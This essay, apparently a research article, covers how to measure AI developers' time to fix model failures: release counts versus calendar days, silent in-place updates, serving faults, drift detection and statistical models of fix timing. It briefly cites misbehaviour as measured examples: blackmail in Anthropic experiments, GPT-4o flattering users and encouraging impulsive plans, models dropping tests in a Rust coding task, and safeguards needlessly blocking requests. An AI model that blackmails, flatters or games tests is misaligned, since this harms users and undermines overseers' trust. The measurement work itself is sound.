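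The order was similar in the blackmail case, where Haiku 4.5 passed 40 days before Opus 4.5. Lines can share training methods or a base model, so a single fix may reach customers on several dates, depending on when each line's next release is due.

These figures show when a low rate first appeared, but they don't establish that Opus 5.5 fixed anything. Establishing that would require a rate for Opus 5, because Opus 5.5 may have improved sharply on its predecessor, or the Opus line may never have had the problem to the same degree as Mythos.

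Which release counts as the fix also depends on the threshold. At 25%, Mythos 5.1 already qualifies, after one release and 84 days. At 5%, Sonnet 5.5 narrowly misses with a rate of 5.1%. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, the sampling error on that figure is about one percentage point either way, so it's unclear from the data whether the true rate is above or below 5%. The gap between Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) is also well within the error, so it isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 does better.

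### Version numbers don't measure the size of a change

A release count gives every release the same weight. Version numbers can't reliably correct for this, because developers choose them and a small step in the number can bring a large change in behaviour. A step from 3.7 to 3.8 is not necessarily a smaller change than one from 2.5 to 3.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measures the effect of replacing a model with its successor and changing nothing else. Each model graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. The queries and human grades came from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. Every model was given the same prompt and run at the setting that makes its answers most repeatable.

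A regression was a case in which the older model gave the same grade as the humans and the newer one did not. With a simple grading prompt called UMBRELA, the regression rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, two generations of Alibaba's open-weight model.

These regression rates must be shares of all grades, correct or not, although Yu and colleagues describe them as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer model lost. GPT-4o mini matched the human grade on 56% of the 2019 passages and 60% of the 2020 ones. GPT-5 mini matched it on 36% and 39%, a fall of at least 20 percentage points. The reported regression rate for that step is 28.0%, and losing 28% of the correct grades would lower accuracy by 17 points at most.

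Dividing each rate by the older model's accuracy gives the share of correct grades lost. For Qwen, that is 22.6% divided by about 59%, or 38%. The table gives this share for the other steps, using the average of the two years' accuracy figures.

| Step | Older model's accuracy | Regressions, share of all grades | Share of correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 2.3% | about 5% |
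| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 59% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 28.0% | about 48% |

Two of these steps raise the version number by 0.1. The newer Gemini misgraded about one in twenty of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly. For Llama, Meta's model family, the share was more than one in four. Llama 3.1 was still a much better grader overall, because it was right on another 21.8% of the passages where Llama 3 had been wrong. A user who looked only at average accuracy would have seen a clear improvement and missed the new errors.

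The study covers a single task, and its results depend on the prompt. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the regression rate was 28.0% with the simple prompt and 11.5% with EXAM, a more elaborate prompt that makes the model work through a list of questions. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, EXAM raised the rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. The Qwen models also differ slightly in size, at 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so comparing them involves more than a change of version.

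The smallest rate, 2.3%, may include some noise and so overstate how much really changed between the two Gemini versions. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times, overall accuracy barely moved. But individual grades can change between runs and cancel out in the average, and each such change could look like a regression. Noise of this kind can't explain the gap between 2.3% and 22.6%, which is far too large.

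Essay grading gives an even closer comparison, because two Claude lines, Sonnet and Opus, both went from version 4.5 to 4.6. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The average score fell by 133 points between the two Sonnet versions and by 19 between the two Opus versions. Sonnet's average had risen by 45 points from version 4 to 4.5.

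On four sets of English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was on average slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet's change wasn't a general move towards stricter marking, either. That small difference is less reliable because the English results were sensitive to the wording of the instructions. Sunkavalli also accessed all the models through Amazon Bedrock, and some of the shifts could come from how that service runs each model.

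Together, the Opus result and Jacopin's show that a release can change one behaviour slightly and another greatly. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, essay scores changed by less than 2% of the scale, but in the Rust test the model went from keeping no tests to keeping all of them. Testers therefore can't use a general measure of a release's size to decide how much weight to give it. It is more practical to count each release as one and publish the measured failure rate beside it.

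### Several models on one day, and one model with two names

Developers often launch several models together. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three tiers, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Counting these as three releases would suggest that OpenAI had three successive chances to correct a failure, when all three models reached customers at the same time. But a failure could be present in one tier and absent from another. For a company-wide count, it makes more sense to count the launch once and report the test result for each tier.

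After launch, the tiers need separate counts because they get new releases at different rates. By 17 November, Sol had three successors (GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2), while Luna had only GPT-6. A failure found in both tiers on launch day could therefore take three releases to fix in Sol and one in Luna, even if the fixes arrived close together.

Names can also leave it unclear where a line begins. GPT-6 Astra had no namesake among the GPT-5.6 models. A tester could treat it as the successor to the most capable GPT-5.6 model, because it took over the top of the range, or treat it as a new line and keep counting Sol models. Both choices are reasonable, but the count includes different releases under each, so the tester has to state which one they made.

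Claude Fable and Claude Mythos pose the opposite problem, since they are one model with two names. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for approved organisations. It called the 5.1 versions two configurations of one model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the 5.2 pair also shares a model. The three underlying models released between June and November become six releases if each name is counted separately.

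For a failure in the model itself, the lower number makes more sense. Anthropic took the same view in its testing when it measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly. In more than 95% of early Fable sessions, the safeguards never passed a request to another model, so users got much the same answers as they would have from Mythos.

Safeguard failures need separate counts for Fable and Mythos. Help Net Security reported that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Someone measuring how long it took to reduce unnecessary blocking should count Fable releases, because an approved cybersecurity company using Mythos had different safeguards and may never have had the problem.

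Anthropic also gave a limited group of customers an earlier Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, before any Fable model existed. A failure present from Mythos Preview onward and fixed in 5.2 would have taken three releases to fix in the Mythos line, but two in the Fable line, which began with Fable 5. Each count would be correct for the customers it describes, but only the Mythos count would include the spring, when access was restricted.

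### Stating the count so that others can repeat it

The best default is to count successive releases in the line where the tester found the failure, up to and including the first one to pass. Most customers want to know how many upgrades they would need, and this count gives that number. If a model in another line passed earlier, the tester should report its name and release date separately, since some customers could have switched to it.

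A few conventions remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Each model in the line after the starting one counts as one release if it has a new version number, however small the change in the number. A model sold under two names counts once when the failure lies in the model itself. A preview for selected customers counts only if the tester says the figure describes those customers. If a developer renames or splits a line, the tester should state which model they are treating as the successor.

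The published figure should come with the test, the threshold, and a list of every release counted, with its date and test result. Untested models should be marked as untested, because readers might otherwise assume they failed. Readers may still disagree about whether Astra continues an older line, even with a good rule, but with the list they can add or remove a model and recalculate.

For the Rust tests, the statement would read: "On Jacopin's prompts, with any dropped test counted as a failure, the Opus line took three releases to pass: Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025, failed), Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025, failed) and Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026, passed). The count starts from Opus 4 (22 May 2025, failed) and covers 259 days. The three failing models had one run each on 22 tests, and Opus 4.6 had ten runs on 28. Sonnet 4 passed on the day Opus 4 came out." Counting every Anthropic release would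 add Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for a total of five.

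## Changes made without a new release

Developers also update models without renaming them. These in-place updates can cause or remove a failure while the release count stays at zero. A silent update is an in-place update that the provider doesn't disclose.

Abraham and Bucknall use a stricter definition, in which a change is silent unless the provider ties it to a named version and an effective date. A change is still silent if the provider says a model has improved but nobody can tell which snapshot the note refers to.

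### What can change under one name

A chatbot's answer depends on at least six things that the developer can change without changing the name users see. Pinning a snapshot, which means requesting it by its identifier, protects customers from only some of these changes.

| What changes | Example | Does pinning a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | OpenAI's retrained GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
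| System prompt | OpenAI's more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | Yes for developers who write their own; no in a chat app |
| Safety filters | Microsoft's Azure adds filters to OpenAI's models by default | No |
| Routing between models | ChatGPT switches paying users from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini once they reach a usage limit | Normally |
| Thinking time | OpenAI's shorter default for GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Only if the customer sets it explicitly |
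| Serving software, which runs the model on the provider's chips | Three faults at Anthropic, August 2025 | No |

Routing can be hard to notice. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported in August that the much smaller GPT-5.5 mini was answering chats they had set to GPT-5.6. The messages were still labeled GPT-5.6 Sol, but one user cited an internal field that listed the mini model. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, but gave no details.

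One name can also cover two models by design. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's chat mode a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation. The version in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT's Work mode didn't change, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's safety report calls the two the July and August versions. A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore incomplete without the date and the product.

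### Failures that came and went between releases

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began rolling out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished rolling out the next day. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

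OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update.

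Without such a test, OpenAI had no failure rate from before or after the rollback to compare with a threshold. The rollback removed whatever the update had added, but it may not have removed flattery altogether, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The restored version might also have failed a test with a strict threshold.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, all under the same name. Someone who tested for flattery only when a new model came out would have missed the episode in which GPT-4o became too flattering.

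The table lists this failure and seven others that began and ended without a new release in the affected model line. The day counts start when the fault began, not when it was first reported. For the teaser phrases, the start date is the model's release, although earlier models may have produced them too.

| Failure | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 Apr 2025 | 29 Apr 2025 | 5 |
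| Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sep 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sep 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes loses the most likely next word | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | 4 Sep 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| GPT-5.2's Extended setting thinks for too short a time | 10 Jan 2026 | 4 Feb 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant ends answers with teasers | 3 Mar 2026 | 16 Mar 2026 | 13 |
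| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code writes worse code under a length limit | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 |

The "fixed" dates come from the developers themselves. OpenAI promised only to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and gave no rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the update would have met a given threshold.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's Standard and Light thinking times because users preferred faster answers, and mistakenly shortened the Extended setting as well. It reported both changes and the fix in one release-note entry dated 4 February, the day it restored Extended. OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the mistake before noticing it, so even under a perfect disclosure policy, the mistake would have gone unreported for the first part of those 25 days.

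### Faults in the software around the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September 2025 that affected models whose weights hadn't changed. In one, the company's servers sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for very long documents. In another, a misconfiguration occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

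The third fault was in the step that chooses the next word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates, and that method sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It also suspected the fault in Claude 3 Opus and undid the change there on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

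The routing fault is the most useful of the three for anyone planning a test, because the share of requests it affected changed so much. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine adjustment on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Around 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so the fault tended to persist for the users it affected, and some users saw a serious decline while others saw none.

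The end date also depends on the service. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of its own platform until 16 September, or Amazon Bedrock until 18 September. For some Bedrock customers, the fault could have lasted up to two weeks longer than the table shows, although it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the Claude Code failures of 2026 to three changes in the product, not the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. It announced the change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after complaints. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing reasoning at every later turn.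 The third was a line in the system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

None of these three changes affected the API, which developers use to call Claude from their own programs. A daily test of Opus 4.6 through the API would have shown a steady score throughout March and April, even though Claude Code users had good reason to complain.

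### Crediting the wrong release

A release can also appear to fix a failure that an earlier in-place update had already fixed. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August versions of that model, which gives scores for several versions of ChatGPT's quick-answering model, including two in-place updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. One test uses difficult prompts to check whether a model produces gory content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

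| Version in ChatGPT | Failure rate on gore prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at release | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 23.5% |

Suppose a tester had set a threshold of 25% and tested each model only when its name changed. GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed and the August GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed, for a release count of one and a fix date of 6 August. In fact, the model had already met the threshold with the update of 28 May, 70 days earlier and with no new release. With a threshold of 20%, the June update would be the fix and GPT-5.6 Sol a relapse. OpenAI's own analysis found Sol's gore score significantly worse than the June update's. (The prompts are deliberately hard, and the tests leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary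 use.)

In the same report, OpenAI computes its comparison scores from the latest version of each older model, not the version it launched. Safety reports from different years can therefore give different figures for the same model name, even if the test hasn't changed.

Claude Code users could have made a similar mistake in April 2026. Anthropic restored the higher thinking effort on 7 April and released Opus 4.7 nine days later. Someone who tested in March and again after the release would have compared Opus 4.6 at medium effort with Opus 4.7 at its default setting, extra high. Part of any improvement would have come from the extra thinking.

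### What providers promise and disclose

*The API does not just change without us telling you* (Willison, 2023) quotes Logan Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, saying that the models in the API were static. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the statement didn't cover ChatGPT, which he suspected was updated more often.

In June 2025, some users suspected that OpenAI had made its o3 model cheaper by quantizing it, which means storing the weights less precisely. Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, replied that the weights were the same, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. Sanders said that a changed model would get a new name in the API, except for chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. Chat users, however, could expect models to change in place. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew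 an o4-mini snapshot on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found more content flags.

A model's behaviour can change even when a company keeps its promise not to change the weights. Willison (2024) recorded Jason Clinton of Anthropic saying in April 2024 that the company's model files never changed after launch and that he saw nowhere drift could happen. The faults of August 2025 were in the software that runs those files and involved no change to the files themselves. Clinton had also described this software as identical everywhere.

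Outsiders mostly cannot check such statements. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess the public documentation and APIs of nine providers. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine offer identifiers that include a version, but only two map their aliases to specific versions, and none lets outsiders verify which model is being served.

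Providers disclose new models far more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of them reveals which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. OpenAI is a partial exception because it uses month names for GPT-5.6 Sol, but testers can't request a snapshot by month.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so another rater might arrive at different totals. The scores of zero are more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. A low score reflects what a company publishes, not how carefully it handles updates internally.

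The scorecard's best example of a name whose underlying model changes is deepseek-chat, an alias run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months, about one every two months. DeepSeek listed these updates in its release notes, but customers who called the alias received every fix and every new fault without changing their code. A test result labelled only "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten releases.

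Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. A tester who records the hash can check later whether the files are still the same. None of the other providers or hosts in the study offers this.

### Detecting changes from outside

Early evidence of drift came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, a figure that Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) repeat in *Test Before You Deploy*. Critics objected that some of the decline came from formatting. The June version often put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running as a program.

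The new formatting marks in GPT-4's answers were a real failure for a company that fed those answers straight into another program, but they weren't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A good test first checks whether the answer has the required format, then removes the marks and checks whether the code works, and records the two results separately.

In small tests, random variation can also look like a change to the system. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 prompts through the web interface, with three to five runs of each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They may be right, but randomness explains the result equally well. If the model normally failed that test in one run out of five, it would pass one day and fail the next 16% of the time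 without any change.

Old logs can provide much more data. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ (2026), the symptoms she reported closely fit Anthropic's later explanation, although it doesn't confirm all her claims. Logs show what happened before anyone suspected a problem, but the work changes from week to week, so harder tasks can look like a worse model.

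Newer methods test directly for changes in the model, without waiting for its answers to get worse. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes two that send very short prompts and request a single token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. One, logprob tracking, works with providers that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

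Log probabilities can reveal changes that are hard to detect from the text alone. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some prompt with a probability of 62%, and an update lowers this to 60%. The log probability moves from −0.478 to −0.511, which a tester can detect with a few requests if the value is normally stable. A tester who only counted how often the model says "yes" would need more than 9,000 answers before the update and as many after it to detect the same change.

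Such a method can run every hour at little cost, but it doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. A harmless improvement to the serving software could trigger it. It also can't detect changes to a chat app's system prompt or thinking time, because it doesn't go through the app. It is best used to decide when to run the full set of behavioural tests.

### A procedure for monitoring one failure

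To pin the model, the tester should request a snapshot by its full identifier and record the identifier returned. The tester should also check the name against the provider's documentation, since a name without a date may be an alias at one company and a fixed snapshot at another. Anthropic's identifiers have had no dates since Claude 4.6, but the company documents them as fixed. The tester should set thinking effort, randomness settings and the system prompt explicitly so that a new default can't affect the results. If another language model grades the answers, the tester should pin that model too, because a change in the grader looks the same as a change in the model being graded.

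It helps to keep the test set fixed and run it on a schedule. The interval between runs should be shorter than the failures the tester hopes to catch. A weekly test has a 57% chance of falling within a four-day fault like the one caused by Claude Code's length limit. A test every three days would have caught both that fault and the GPT-4o episode, provided it measured the right behaviour. The interval also limits how precisely the tester can date a fix.

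The chat product is best tested separately, using an ordinary account, the default settings and a new conversation for each prompt, because earlier messages and stored memories can alter the answers. Spreading the runs over several accounts also helps, because with a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, all the requests from one session might go to a bad server or all to a good one. Automated testing may breach the terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broad clauses on competing products that could cover it.

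Testers should record the date and time, product, displayed model name, settings and full answer for each run. They should also save copies of the provider's changelog and release notes, since companies sometimes add an explanation weeks after a change. A tester who learns of a new failure can then search the saved answers for its first appearance.

**Separate real changes from sampling noise.** The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the change. If the failure rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each period is roughly

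*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It assumes the runs are independent.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | about 36 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 23% | about 2,900 |

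Faults that affect few requests take many more test runs to detect, as Anthropic's misrouting shows. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally failed a test 5% of the time and every misrouted request failed. In early August, when 0.8% of requests were affected, a tester would have needed nearly 14,000 runs in each of the periods being compared to notice the change. In the worst hour, about 70 would have been enough. Outside testing therefore works well for faults that reach many users but poorly for rare ones, which are easier to find through complaints from the people affected.

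Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a daily test will raise about 18 a year even if the model never changes. Repeating the test with fresh runs after each alarm, and counting only the alarms that recur, cuts this to about one. Testers can also run the same prompts on an open-weight model on their own computer. If both models' scores move together, the likely cause is the testing software.

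When the test finds a fix between releases, the tester should report a release count of zero, along with the dates and the product. For the gore test, the entry would read: "GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, threshold 25%: failed at release, passed after the in-place update of 28 May 2026, zero releases."

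## Converting release counts into days

Converting a past release count into days is simple arithmetic. If a developer releases a model every *D* days and someone finds a failure *u* days before the next release, a fix in the *N*th release arrives after *u* + (*N* − 1) × *D* days. When failures come to light at random moments, *u* averages half an interval, so:

average wait = *D* × (average count − ½)

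A count of two therefore means about 548 days with a release every 365 days, and about 45 days with a release every 30.

An average gap can still misstate how long a particular fix took. In the blackmail case, the two releases from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 took 186 days, but the average Opus gap of 70 days gives an estimate of 140.

Converting release counts into days only describes fixes that have already happened. Estimating how many releases a fix would have taken on a different schedule requires an assumption about how fixes come about, and the estimate varies a lot between even very simple models of that process.

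### If a fix takes a fixed amount of work

In the first model, engineers need *L* days to build a fix, which goes out with the next release after that. On average, *L*/*D* releases pass while they work, and the finished fix then waits half an interval:

average count = *L*/*D* + 1

average wait = *L* + *D*/2

A fix that needs 120 days of work arrives after an average of 1.3 releases and 303 days when releases come every 365 days. When they come every 30 days, it arrives after an average of 5 releases and 135 days. The shorter cycle almost quadruples the release count but cuts the wait by more than half, even though the engineers work at the same speed.

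On the yearly schedule, about two thirds of these fixes make the first release and the rest make the second, and users wait 120 to 485 days. On the monthly schedule, every fix makes the fifth release, and users wait 120 to 150 days.

People may also find a failure soon after a release, when they first try the new model. If someone finds it on release day, the fix takes one release (365 days) on the yearly schedule and four releases (120 days) on the monthly one. The yearly schedule is still faster when measured in releases but slower in days.

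Developers also stop changing a model some time before release so they can test it. A fix that misses this cut-off has to wait for the following release. If the cut-off comes *C* days before each release, *L* becomes *L* + *C* in both formulas.

| Cut-off before release | Yearly: releases | Yearly: days | Monthly: releases | Monthly: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 303 | 5 | 135 |
| 30 days | 1.4 | 333 | 6 | 165 |
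| 90 days | 1.6 | 393 | 8 | 225 |

A 90-day cut-off adds 90 days to a fix on either schedule, but that is three releases if the developer releases monthly and only a quarter of a release if it releases yearly. With monthly releases, the next three models are already closed to changes when a failure is reported. An outsider who sees the same known failure in all three might wrongly conclude that the developer is ignoring it.

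Outsiders seldom learn when an AI developer freezes a model, but Google publishes these dates for its Chrome browser. According to Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, engineers split off the code for each version 29 days before its release on the old four-week cycle, and 22 days before on the two-week cycle that began in September 2026. The interval halved, but the cut-off shrank by only a quarter. By the formula, a finished fix used to wait 43 days on average to reach users and now waits 29. Its release count went up, from 2.0 to 2.6. (Urgent security fixes can go out sooner, in weekly updates.)

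### If each release has the same chance of success

In the second model, every release has the same probability *p* of fixing the failure, however long ago the previous one came out. The fix therefore takes an average of 1/*p* releases on any schedule. If *p* is 50%, that average is two releases, which means 548 days on the yearly schedule and 45 on the monthly one.

The best case for counting releases is that a developer changes a model's behaviour mainly through new rounds of training, and each round is one attempt. Engineers collect complaints about the current model, decide which ones to address, adjust the training data or the rewards, run their tests and ship the result. They can't fully predict what the training will do, so the outcome of each round is partly a matter of chance. If this is right, the release count measures how good a developer is at fixing a failure per attempt, while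 the number of days mostly measures how often it tries.

There is some evidence that behaviour can change sharply between versions, for better or worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points in xAI's Grok. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's open-weight Gemma models succeeded 19% of the time on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4, though with only three runs per model.

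Such jumps also occur in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the rate of harassing content rose from 32 to 70 per 100,000 replies between two GPT-5-series deployments. These results fit a new random outcome with each release better than steady daily progress. But the simple model leaves out failures that return after being fixed.

### Whether a monthly release is a full attempt

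The second model only works if a monthly release is as likely to fix the failure as a yearly one. That seems doubtful, because a team can do less in a month than in a year. For example, when Google moved Chrome from a six-week to a four-week cycle in 2021, it said it wouldn't ship more features as a result. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) write in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that each release on Chrome's two-week cycle has a smaller scope.

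For language models, Epoch AI's capability scores allow a similar comparison:

| Period | Releases | Days | Points gained | Points per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 | 1 | 444 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 6 | 428 | 18.6 | 3.1 |

The two periods are almost equally long and brought similar capability gains, but the second included six Opus releases. The gain per release fell by about four fifths, while the gain per day rose slightly. Each score is uncertain by a few points, which is far too little to explain the drop in gain per release.

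Correcting a failure is different from raising a benchmark score, so a modest release can still contain a full attempt at fixing one failure. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, extra fine-tuning on thousands of examples was enough to correct the behavior, and a team could fit that into a month. The equal-attempts argument is therefore most plausible for narrow failures that take little work to fix, and weakest for those that need a lot of new data or a redesigned training stage.

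If the size of each attempt to fix the failure instead shrinks in proportion to the interval between releases, the chance of success depends only on the number of days in that interval. A yearly release with a 50% chance of fixing the failure would then correspond to monthly releases with a chance of about 5.5% each, and the average number of releases needed for a fix would rise from 2 to 18.

### If each day has the same chance of bringing a fix

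In the third model, which starts from that assumption, a fix has the same small chance of becoming ready each day. The model is easiest to describe by its half-life *H*, the time after which half of all such failures have a fix ready. The chance of having a fix within *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*H*).

With a half-life of 180 days, a release 365 days after discovery has about a 75% chance of including the fix, compared with about 11% for a release 30 days after discovery. Fixes take 260 days on average, which is longer than the half-life because a few take very long. Putting 260 days into the first model's formulas gives the averages in the table, which has no cut-off.

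| Model | Yearly: releases | Yearly: days | Monthly: releases | Monthly: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days of work | 1.3 | 303 | 5 | 135 |
| 50% chance per release | 2 | 548 | 2 | 45 |
| Half-life of 180 days | 1.7 | 442 | 9.7 | 275 |

On the monthly schedule, the release count can rise or stay the same, depending on the model, but the time to fix always falls. A shorter time to fix after a developer speeds up its releases is therefore weak evidence that its engineers have become faster. In the first and third models, the time falls only because finished fixes wait less for a release.

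### Choosing a clock from data

Choosing between releases and days is an old type of problem in statistics. An aircraft part's age can be measured in years, flight hours or landings, and any of these could best predict when it will fail. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, use this example to ask what makes a good time scale. Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, had earlier looked for a single scale that would explain a pattern of failures simply. In their medical example, each woman had two time scales, her age and the time since the birth of her first child.

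Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, gives an exact definition. Let *X* be the age at which a unit fails and *t* the reading of some clock at age *x*. The clock is ideal if

Pr(*X* ≥ *x*, given the unit's history of use) = *G*(*t*)

where *G* is the same function for every unit. Two units with the same reading then have the same chance of having survived, even if one is old and lightly used and the other is new and heavily used. Duchesne proves that failure times measured on an ideal clock are statistically independent of how people used the units.

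The time taken to fix a language-model failure can be counted in releases or in days. The better unit is the one in which the distribution of fix times stays the same when the release schedule changes. To find it, a tester can collect failures from a slow and a fast schedule and plot the share still unfixed, first against releases and then against days. The curves for the two schedules should coincide in the better unit.

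For example, if each release has a 50% chance of fixing any given failure that testers found on release day, a quarter of those failures remain after two more releases, whether releases are yearly or monthly. After 60 days, however, all of them remain on the yearly schedule and a quarter on the monthly one. If the failures instead have a half-life of 180 days, about a quarter remain after a year on both schedules, but after one release 25% remain on the yearly schedule and 89% on the monthly one.

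Calendar time and release counts may both be inexact clocks, and Duchesne also considers clocks that combine two measures, such as *t* = days + *k* × releases, where *k* is the number of days that one release counts for. A *k* near zero would favour calendar time, and a very large *k* would favour counting releases.

Software engineers have changed their unit of time before. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), models of how often programs fail used only calendar time until 1975, and the formula that fitted best varied from project to project. John Musa of Bell Labs then proposed execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. A program that runs all day has more chances to fail in a week than one that runs for an hour a day.

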